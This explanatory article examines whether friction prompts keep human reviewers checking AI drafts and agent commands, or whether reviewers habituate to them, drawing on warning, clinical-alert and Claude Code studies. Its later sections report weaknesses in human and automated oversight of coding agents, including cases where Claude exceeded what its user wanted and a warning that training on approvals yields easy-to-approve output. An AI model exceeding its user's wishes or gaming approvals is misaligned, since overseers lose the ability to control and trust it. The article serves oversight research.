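# Do friction prompts make human reviewers check AI outputs, or do reviewers habituate to them?

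## What are friction prompts, and what does it mean to habituate to them?

A friction prompt is an interface step designed to slow or interrupt a reviewer before the software accepts an approval. Organisations add these prompts where a person must sign off an AI system's work, such as a letter, a code change or a decision on a claim. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and an employee reviews 200 drafts a day. For each draft, the approve button stays grey for fifteen seconds. She then ticks a box beside the words "I have reviewed this", presses approve, and clicks "confirm" in a dialog. About 196 of the 200 drafts are fine. After 20 working days she has repeated this sequence about 4,000 times, and she could have approved all but about 80 of the drafts unread without harm.

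The grey button is a minimum viewing time, also called a dwell-time check: a rule that keeps the approve button disabled until a set time has passed. Its purpose is to make her spend time, on the theory that someone who cannot approve for fifteen seconds may as well read. Nothing ties those seconds to the draft, though, and she can spend them on her phone. (Time on page is a different thing. It is the recorded interval between opening an item and deciding on it, a measurement and not a barrier.)

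The tick-box is an attestation, a statement that the reviewer ticks, signs or types to say that she did the review. If it works, it is because she feels responsible for a claim she has put her name to and wants it to be true. The dialog is a forced confirmation, an action she must take before she can approve the draft, and it is meant to make her look at the content again. Forced confirmations range from a single click, which requires no knowledge of the draft, to retyping a detail such as the sum payable. She has to find the sum to retype it, but she can do that without checking whether it is right.

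Some designs require more thought than this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several under the name "strategic friction". In one, the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the machine's. Another shows her a question, such as what assumption the approval rests on, when the stakes are high. Designs that make people reason about a case before or while they see the AI's answer are called cognitive forcing functions.

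Much of the research on how prompts lose their effect concerns security warnings and hospital alerts, which, unlike the insurer's prompts, are triggered by a possible problem in the case at hand. A browser warning, for example, appears because a detector found something suspicious about that site. The insurer's timer, box and dialog appear on every draft, good or bad, so the reviewer learns nothing about a draft from seeing them.

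### Why organisations use them

Part of the reason is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article does not prescribe a timer or tick-box, and it does not apply yet. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, gave businesses more time. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include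 recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that 2017 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require more than "a token review", so the restriction still applies if a reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, and Uber has appealed. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair: "These decisions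 should first have been reviewed by a human." The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22, but a draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital-rights group EDRi.

Britain, by contrast, has permitted most significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards. The law counts a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes what would count as meaningful. The human should review every decision about a person while it can still change, have the authority and training to change it, and consider the relevant data. Spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved. The final guidance was still to come in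 mid-November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO has already observed that a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because of a low automated score may not have been meaningfully involved.

That duty to keep a record explains much of the appeal of friction prompts. Data Protection Report (2019), summarising the regulator's thinking, warned firms that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. A timer and a ticked box produce a log entry for every item at almost no cost. A prompt can therefore keep generating evidence of review long after it has stopped helping reviewers catch errors.

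### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The psychologists Richard Thompson and William Spencer drew up the first list of its behavioural characteristics in 1966. *Habituation revisited*, published by Rankin and colleagues in 2009, kept most of that list and added one item, on long-term habituation. Its definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes any decline caused by tired senses or muscles, so habituation counts as a form of learning.

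Several items on the list apply to the insurer's prompts. The response falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Learning in Plants* states that it falls faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak, and a small grey box that appears every two minutes is both. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response at least partly returns, which is called recovery. But according to the version of the list in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, each new round of repetition then weakens the response faster or further than the last. A reviewer might therefore look at the dialog properly on Monday morning, after a weekend without prompts, but keep doing so for less time each week.

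Habituation also generalises, so a response that has weakened to one stimulus is weaker to similar ones. Someone who dismisses cookie banners and update notices all day may be partly habituated to her employer's new confirmation dialog before she first sees it. However, Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting where it developed, so she might still notice the same dialog in a different program.

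Designers hope to exploit the last property, dishabituation, in which a strong novel stimulus can bring back the response to the old one. In their 1970 dual-process theory, Philip Groves and Thompson proposed that repetition sets off two processes, one that weakens the specific response and another, sensitisation, that raises general arousal. Behaviour reflects both. On this account, a novel stimulus temporarily raises arousal without undoing the habituation. The standard list is partly consistent with this, since it includes the finding that the novel stimulus also loses its effect when repeated. A flashing banner might therefore make reviewers more attentive for a few minutes without reversing their habituation to the prompt. Designers who change the look of the prompt itself are relying on something slightly different, that the new version resembles the old one too little for the weakened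 response to carry over.

Habituation in computer users is easy to confuse with habit, but *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, distinguishes them. Habit is a learned sequence of acts, such as clicking "confirm" before the dialog has finished loading. Habituation comes earlier, at the point of attention, and happens without the person's knowledge, so asking people whether they still read the warnings is a poor way to detect it. The team put participants in a brain scanner on five days and tracked their eyes while they looked at security warnings and ordinary software images. Participants rated the severity of each image, as instructed, 99.8% of the time and rated the warnings as more severe than the other images, so they were clearly doing the task. Yet with repetition, their eyes settled on the warnings fewer times and visual areas of the brain responded less.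 Vance and colleagues conclude that people may fail to notice that a warning is new, not just disregard it.

This result is awkward for friction prompts because people kept performing the required action and giving sensible answers while looking at the warnings less and less. However, the study measured attention to warnings among people lying in a scanner with no other work to do, so it doesn't show how many errors an inattentive reviewer would miss.

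### Other reasons for clicking through

Reviewers can approve a request without reading it for reasons other than habituation. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "approval fatigue" for what happens when users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, keep approving requests until they stop paying close attention. The phrase is convenient, but it covers several problems that need different remedies.

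Habituation is different from fatigue, which makes a reviewer worse at everything as the shift goes on, including at prompts she has never seen before. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* uses reversibility to distinguish the two, but that test is weak in an office because a night away from work lets both a tired reviewer and a habituated one recover. A better test is to show her a redesigned prompt late in the shift. If it restores her attention without any rest, the problem was mostly habituation. If it doesn't but a break does, she was tired and needs shorter sessions or a change of task, since more friction would lengthen her day without helping.

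Reasoned neglect looks like habituation from the outside, but the reviewer has decided to skip the check. If a proper check takes three minutes and 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, checking them all takes 50 hours and finds at best one error every two and a half hours. Skipping the check is sensible when the usual error is a clumsy sentence. If the usual error is a wrongly refused claim, skipping is not sensible for the insurer or the customer, though it may still be for a reviewer whose manager counts drafts per hour. Reviewers who skip checks for this reason know they are doing it and can explain why. They should also change their behaviour once they are credibly told that errors have become more common or more serious, whereas a habituated reviewer may ignore that notice too. The remedy is to make checking worth the trouble, by showing prompts only where the risk is higher or by changing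 what the organisation rewards.

These two explanations are less distinct than they sound. *Habituation as optimal filtering* explains why habituation exists by starting from what an organism loses when it responds to false alarms. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when something touches them, which interrupts photosynthesis, but it reopens them during rain even though the drops keep falling. On this view, habituation is a reasonable policy towards stimuli that have turned out to be harmless, and it requires no reasoning. Both explanations therefore predict that a prompt which nearly always precedes a sound draft will lose its force. They differ on how quickly behaviour should change when the facts change.

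Trust in the machine is a different problem again, since it may have nothing to do with the prompt. A reviewer can wait out the timer, read every line of the draft and still approve a wrong answer because she assumes the system knows better. This is called overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. It can appear on the first draft, before any prompt has been repeated. It can be detected by giving reviewers the same cases with and without the AI's answer, and checking whether they make mistakes when they see the answer that they avoid when they don't. Restyling the dialog will not help such a reviewer, but it might help to make her commit to her own judgement first or to show her cases the system got wrong.

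One person can be all of these within a week. An organisation that measures only how fast people click cannot tell which of them it is dealing with.

### Detection rate and base rate

Whatever the cause, the harm comes from the wrong outputs that get through. The detection rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. Anyone can reach 100% detection by rejecting everything, so we also need the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer rejects. The base rate is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong or dangerous. In the table, three invented reviewers each see the same 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, a base rate of 2%.

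| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 980) | Approval rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 19 | 11 | 97% | 95% | 1.1% |
| Middling | 10 | 20 | 97% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Not reading | 1 | 29 | 97% | 5% | 3.0% |

All three approve 970 outputs, so the approval rate doesn't show whether review is excellent or useless. The last does about as well as chance, since rejecting 30 outputs at random would catch an average of 0.6 wrong ones.

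Overall accuracy is also misleading. A fourth reviewer who approved everything would be right 980 times in 1,000. The middling reviewer, who stops ten errors but wrongly rejects twenty correct outputs, is right only 970 times, so a manager who ranked staff by accuracy would put her below the reviewer who approved everything.

Because so few outputs contain errors, even a useful prompt barely changes the figures that organisations usually watch. If a new design raised detection from 50% to 60% without changing false rejections, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to 96.8%. A rise in approvals over several months is just as hard to interpret, since reviewers may have stopped objecting or the model may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the system can learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such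 as confident summaries that nobody feels the need to check.

Ordinary work usually contains too few errors to measure reviewers' detection rate directly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses the same proportions, 20 defects in 1,000 items, to discuss automated graders, and the arithmetic also applies to human reviewers. A sample of 100 items in their natural mix contains two defects, so each miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects in the sample, each miss changes it by only 2.5 points, but the results then need reweighting to reflect the natural mix.

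## How fast do people stop heeding a repeated warning?

Errors are rare in ordinary work, so Vance and colleagues made more than a third of the items dangerous in a field experiment with phone apps. They followed the same people for three weeks.

### Three weeks of permission screens

The team built an app store but told the students using it that the researchers had no connection with it. Every weekday the store offered ten little-known apps, and each student had to install three on their own phone and rank them. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper or setting an alarm. Four were meant to be unacceptable in any app: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four before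 they started. The team told them to refuse any app that requested one, and warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

This screen appeared for every app, safe or risky, so students could identify a risky app only by reading the screen. In that respect it resembles the insurer's confirmation dialog more than a browser warning. Adherence, the share of warnings about a real risk that people heed, is therefore close to a detection rate in this study.

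The students saw an average of 4.74 screens a day. Of the 7,248 screens in total, 2,695 listed a risky permission. For 55 students the screen always looked the same. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks, by which time a typical student had seen about 70 screens. (Another 47 students saw a screen that kept changing its appearance, and their adherence fell only to 76%.)

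Staying careful was probably easier in the experiment than it is in AI review. With a base rate of 37%, the students met a risky permission nearly every day, whereas the insurer's reviewer meets a bad draft about once in 50. The students also lost little by refusing an app, since the store offered nine others. The risky permissions were four fixed phrases that the students had already learned. An error in a draft letter can take any form, so a reviewer would probably start below 87%.

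Of the 134 students who began, the analysis excludes 32 who took no part after the first seven days. If they were less conscientious than those who stayed, the published figures overstate how well all 134 would have done.

Vance and colleagues also acknowledge that habituation may not explain the whole fall in adherence. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were "crying wolf" and stopped heeding them, which would be reasoned neglect rather than habituation. The team replies that students with the changing screen had just as little to fear and yet remained more careful. This is a fair explanation of the gap between the two groups, which was 21 percentage points by the end. It doesn't explain why adherence also fell by 11 points among students with the changing screen. Some of that fall could be due to boredom or to students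 deciding the warnings were false alarms.

A survey at the end of the experiment counts somewhat against the crying-wolf account. Students rated how much each permission concerned them on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the risky ones an average of 6.03 and the safe ones 1.97. They still found the risky permissions alarming, even though many of them had stopped refusing those permissions. However, a student could dislike the idea of an app deleting photos and still have decided that this particular store was harmless.

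### The decline as a formula

The team fitted a statistical model to the 2,695 risky screens. It works in log-odds. The odds of heeding a warning are the chance of heeding it divided by the chance of ignoring it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For the unchanging screen, and leaving out the other terms for now, the model is:

log-odds of heeding = 2.082 − 0.027 × warnings seen

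The probability of heeding a warning is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Before any warnings, the log-odds are 2.082, so the odds of heeding are about 8 to 1 and the probability is 89%. Each further warning multiplies the odds by e^(−0.027), or 0.973, a cut of just under 3%. These cuts compound over three weeks at 4.74 screens a day.

| Warnings seen | Point in the experiment | Log-odds | Odds of heeding | Probability of heeding |
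|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 2.082 | 8.0 to 1 | 89% |
| 24 | End of week 1 | 1.434 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 47 | End of week 2 | 0.813 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 71 | End of week 3 | 0.165 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |

The first and last rows are close to the 87% and 55% that the team observed. By this formula, after 77 warnings a student would be as likely to ignore a risky permission as to heed it.

The formula leaves out recovery after breaks. In the full model, a break of a day or more adds 0.787 to the log-odds of heeding, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, but only for the first risky screen a student sees afterward. After 71 warnings, that raises the probability of heeding from 54% to 72%. A break therefore offsets the effect of about 29 warnings on that screen. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.414, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

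The table also leaves out large differences between people. The number of warnings and the other measured factors explained about 10% of the variation in whether students heeded a warning. Adding a separate baseline for each student raised that to about 35%. The table describes a typical student, and a group with that average would include some people who refused nearly every risky app in the third week and others who had mostly stopped refusing them.

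There is also reason to doubt the shape of the curve. In the table, adherence drops by 8 points in the first week, 12 in the second and 15 in the third, whereas habituation usually produces the steepest fall first. The steepening is an assumption of the team's model, in which every warning lowers the log-odds of adherence by the same amount, not a finding of the experiment. For the same reason, the formula can't be relied on far beyond 71 warnings. Applied to the insurer's reviewer, who sees 200 dialogs a day, it predicts that she would be heeding fewer than 4% of them by the end of her first shift.

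### How much attention comes back overnight

The same team's five-day brain-scanner experiment shows more of how attention declines. Sixteen people took part, but a scanner fault left 15 for analysis. Each day they saw 160 security warnings and 100 pictures of ordinary software, for three seconds each. Half of the warnings looked the same every time, and each of those appeared four times a day. Twenty of the software pictures were new each day, so the researchers could separate a weaker response to familiar images from general tiredness.

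An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail. Across all the warnings, people averaged 9.1 fixations per showing on the first day, 8.1 on the second and third, 7.7 on the fourth and 7.35 on the fifth. More than half of the week's decline came by the second day, as habituation theory would predict.

Attention partly recovered between sessions. Within a day, each repeat of a warning reduced the number of fixations by about a quarter of a fixation, so the fourth showing got about 0.76 fewer than the first. By the next morning, people had regained 0.37 of a fixation, roughly half the loss. The brain scans showed a similar pattern, with a clear overnight recovery on the second, third and fourth days but none on the fifth.

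The eye-tracking data weakly suggested that recovery shrinks each time, as the standard account of habituation implies, but neither the brain scans nor the field experiment confirmed this. Either way, recovery over these five days was too small to stop the overall decline.

### Warnings that people have never seen before

The figures so far come from people who had seen the same warning, or the same kind of warning, many times. If habituation generalises, people may also tune out a warning that is new to them. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 600 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

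The participants looked at web pages containing pictures of Batman and sorted them into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each. After each picture a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. At some point a security warning appeared instead of the score. Half of the participants got it after their first picture, before they had seen any score boxes, and half after their fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 of them. Everybody saw only one warning. The researchers had led them to believe that the web pages were live and that the risk to their computers was real, and comments afterwards suggest that the deception worked. ("I got bamboozled," one wrote.)

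Two of the warnings resembled the score box. One asked permission to know the user's location. About 25% of people clicked through it when it appeared at the first picture, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 score boxes. For a request to install a browser add-on, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, but this result is less certain because the margin of error includes no change. Two other messages, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet containing macros, looked different from the score box. People were no more likely to click through these at the fifteenth picture than at the first.

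Fourteen harmless notices in a task of about five minutes reduced adherence to an unfamiliar warning by about 20 points. In the phone experiment, adherence to the unchanging screen took more than two weeks to fall that much.

To test whether people sped up only because they were tired or used to clicking quickly, the team showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants took about 4.2 seconds to dismiss the first picture and 4.0 to dismiss the fifteenth, a difference small enough to be chance. For the location warning, the time fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1. Response times to the score box dropped sharply and flattened out after about four showings.

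The evidence that resemblance caused the carry-over is good but not conclusive. The four messages differed in more than their looks. Even when the message about saving a program came first, only about 3% of people went ahead, perhaps because a program download made no sense in a picture-sorting task, a mismatch the researchers acknowledge. Responses to that message also sped up by about half a second between the first and fifteenth pictures (p = 0.021), though the researchers treat this as no change. A cleaner test would show the same warning in two visual styles.

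Companies usually build their software from a standard set of dialogs. This is a problem for friction prompts, because an approval dialog then tends to have the same grey box and blue button as every routine notice.

### What people do in real browsers

Experiments may exaggerate habituation, because researchers show people many warnings and the danger is usually fake. Browser telemetry, the usage data that browsers send back to their makers, records what people do outside studies. Akhawe and Felt used it in *Alice in Warningland* (2013) to observe more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

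Click-through rates varied by browser and type of warning. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords) and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through more of the SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't establish that its connection to a site is secure. The rate for these was a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The researchers, quoted in WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), explain Chrome's figure by suggesting that either people were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was "annoying users with invalid warnings and possibly causing warning fatigue". They also advised designers to limit the number of warnings that people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

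These figures don't show how the same person's behaviour changed from the first warning to the hundredth, so they don't measure decline. They do limit how pessimistic we should be, because many of these people had used browsers for years and still obeyed nine in ten of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings. This may be partly because such warnings are rare, which gives people time to recover between them, and partly because they are usually right.

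The telemetry also shows that a poor response rate can be at least partly reversed. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people more firmly towards the safe choice, and adherence in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%. An increase that large suggests that years of SSL warnings had not permanently made people unresponsive to them. But the redesign changed both the warning's appearance and how strongly it steered people, so the increase doesn't show how much of the earlier failure was due to habituation.

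### Hospital alerts

Records from hospitals and clinics cover longer periods. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's file, the software may warn of a drug interaction or suggest a test that is due. Clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to a range cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

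Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* describes a study of 157,000 alerts shown to 1,718 outpatient providers around Boston. The providers overrode 52% of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53% of those overrides clinically appropriate. Providers therefore inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all alerts, about half the total override rate.

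Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for why clinicians override so many alerts. Under "cognitive overload", clinicians receive too much information at once to pick out what matters. Under "desensitization", which is close to habituation, they respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before. The team examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The records contained nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

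The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms for each extra reminder per patient visit, which would take a clinician from accepting 20% of reminders to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning the clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

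These figures compare different clinicians and don't track what happened when one clinician started receiving more reminders. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have better reasons not to follow them. The team adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but that is a crude measure of how difficult a visit is.

The data gave little support to the desensitisation explanation. If repetition makes clinicians less responsive to alerts, they should accept a new reminder often in its first months and less often later. Only six new reminders, with data from 46 clinicians, had run for long enough and reached enough people to test this. Acceptance of one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before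 declining slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

Unlike Ancker and colleagues, Embi and Leonard (2012) found a decline in their hospital study, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*. They followed alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the share of alerts that doctors responded to fell slowly, from about 50% to about 35%. The decline among students with the unchanging app screen was nearly three times as large in log-odds and took a twelfth of the time.

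In the trial-alert study, doctors' referrals of patients to the trial declined faster and further than their responses to the alerts, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. An organisation that counts completed confirmations could similarly miss that its reviewers are checking AI outputs less.

### Cookie banners

The most direct test of whether more frequent prompts reduce attention comes from cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept or reject tracking. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) paid people in the United States to install a browser extension that displayed banners as they browsed for a week. The extension applied people's choices wherever it could, so the choices had consequences. One randomly assigned group saw a banner at most once every ten minutes, and the other at most once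 every 60 minutes. The main analysis covers 563 people.

The groups accepted, rejected and closed banners at similar rates, and the estimated difference in how often they closed a banner without making a choice was 0.3 percentage points. Farronato and colleagues conclude that more frequent banners did not cause choice fatigue. They add that the difference in exposure may have been too small, since the first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%.

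A rough calculation supports that caution. People in the study visited about 53 different sites a week, so one group would have seen around 28 banners by the end of the week and the other 16. Because that gap built up gradually, it averaged only about six banners over the week. If banners lost their effect as quickly as the app-permission screens did, six more banners would raise the closing rate by about three percentage points. The experiment's margin of error was about plus or minus six points, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

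The share of people closing banners without choosing rose by about two percentage points a day, or 14 over the week. Farronato and colleagues think participants were probably losing interest in the study. But when they compared each participant's later choices with their own earlier ones, closing increased by 2.3 percentage points for every ten further sites visited, while the number of days elapsed no longer made a clear difference. Repetition may therefore have mattered more than the headline result suggests, but this isn't proof, because the researchers did not control how many sites each person visited.

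Just over half of the participants believed that closing a banner rejected all cookies, so for them it may have been a quick way to make a choice. Unlike an approval dialog, which has a right answer for each item, a cookie banner has none, so it is impossible to say whether the people who closed more banners were deciding worse.

### Why the results differ

The studies probably disagree partly because their participants had different starting points. The students in the phone experiment had just learned which permissions to refuse and were looking at an unfamiliar screen. They began at 87%, which left plenty of room for a decline. The clinicians in New York typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. They may already have been habituated to a seventh or seventieth reminder in the same format, as the people who had dismissed 14 score boxes were to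 the location warning. Ancker and colleagues accept that heavy exposure may have hidden further desensitisation. Their flat trends are therefore weak evidence that repetition is harmless, and may show what happens after most of the harm has occurred.

Overload and habituation can also operate together. Overload depends on how many prompts a person faces at once, and habituation on how many they have seen before. If a clinic cut its reminders from five per visit to two, overload would ease at the next visit, even for reminders the clinician had seen hundreds of times, but habituation would take longer to fade. The 30% figure describes overload and the phone experiment mostly describes habituation, so the two results don't contradict each other.

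What people gain by responding also matters. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may match how often they respond to an alert to how often it turns out to be useful, which psychologists call probability matching. If so, a reminder that often identifies patients who need a vaccine could keep the same acceptance rate for years. Data on repeated alerts fit this idea. Clinicians overrode later copies of a reminder 88% of the time if they had overridden the first one for that patient, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A clinician who has already judged that a reminder doesn't apply to a patient has little reason to reconsider, and can dismiss later copies quickly without having habituated to them.

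Together, the studies suggest that people's attention to a repeated prompt falls within the first few showings, while their response rate falls more slowly and levels off at a point that depends on how often the prompt is worth heeding. No single study has tested both claims on the same people. If they are right, reviewers should end up rarely heeding the insurer's dialog, because so few of the drafts behind it are wrong.

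Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia illustrate this mixture of causes (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*). Some failed to notice alerts, some recognised them from a title or colour and cancelled them without reading further, and others found them exhausting because they tried to work out each one. Alerts that were dismissed quickly could still help, since several doctors found that a familiar alert could jog their memory before they closed it. Some had started reading alerts properly again after making a mistake, but one explained that this didn't last because when nothing goes wrong for a long time "your brain kind of becomes complacent again".

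## Do people approving AI actions and drafts show the same decline?

The AI company Anthropic has measured a decline among people approving an AI agent's commands, although its test can't separate habituation from several other causes. Studies of people checking AI-written text and code mostly show that reviewers miss many errors, not that they miss more over time.

### One dangerous command per session

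Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode it shows a permission prompt first, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people respond to them. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

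Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. In log-odds, this drop is roughly as large as the one produced by 50 unchanging permission screens in the phone experiment, but it happened within one session instead of over two weeks.

In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they also refused about 3% of those, the testers who had seen 50 prompts were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

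The company also doesn't say how many testers saw the command late. If no group refused more than 17% of the time, averaging implies that the late group had at most about 300 people, so the 5% figure reflects perhaps 15 refusals or fewer. Even so, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance unless the late group was very small.

### Could something other than habituation explain the drop?

Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. The decline could therefore reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly see more prompts in the same time. Suppose half the testers are careful readers who always have a 22% chance of refusing a dangerous command, and half are fast clickers who always have a 5% chance. If the command appears half an hour into the session, the careful readers might have seen 20 prompts by then and the fast clickers 60.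 The refusal rate would be 22% after 20 prompts and 5% after 60, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. The overall rate would be 13.5%, almost exactly what the company found. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to randomise the number of earlier prompts for each tester and record who left before reaching the dangerous one.

Tiredness could also lower the refusal rate as a session goes on, and the company reports no comparison with testers who took a break or saw a redesigned prompt.

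Some testers may have stopped reading because they had little reason to continue. They weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted every file. After 50 harmless prompts, they also had good evidence that the environment was safe. A developer with months of work on the machine has much more to lose. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so developers at their desks might also check less carefully than the testers did.

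The late commands probably weren't harder to recognise. The company ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that can replace the prompts, and it blocked 89% of them regardless of how long the session had lasted. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so in this test a person answering prompts after the automated check would have added very little.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Its earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. In it, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrote that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. Anthropic found some of those cases because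 an employee had refused the action, so people working on real projects do catch some bad commands, but the article doesn't estimate what share they catch.

Even if habituation caused the whole drop, it would explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command when it came early. But that early figure may include some habituation, since professional testers have presumably dismissed many similar dialogs in other programs. Attention to a repeated dialog can also fall within the first few showings, and the company doesn't say how many prompts count as "early". The refusal rate on the first prompt would be more informative.

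### Why do people reject plans but not commands?

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. Neither figure measures how often people catch bad actions, and better models could account for the increase. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

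Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, about 13 times the rate for single commands. If they had stopped caring what the agent did, they would presumably approve plans as readily as commands.

This may be partly because plans are easier to understand. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, whereas a command can hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. It attributes 105 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to failures of user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action.

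An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, supports this explanation. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four approval screens and gave them 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. People shown an ordinary prompt with a short description caught 45% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. A fourth screen, which connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, reached 76%, but the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fourth screen, and false rejections rose from 8% to 14%. Since nobody made more than 12 decisions after two practice trials, habituation to the prompt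 can hardly explain why people with the ordinary one missed over half of the unsafe requests.

Plans may also need changing more often. A user may reject a plan just to change the order of the work, without having spotted anything dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65% said they step in because an agent has misunderstood the task and 54% because it has chosen a poor or overcomplicated approach, both of which a developer can see in a plan. Only 34% mentioned risky commands.

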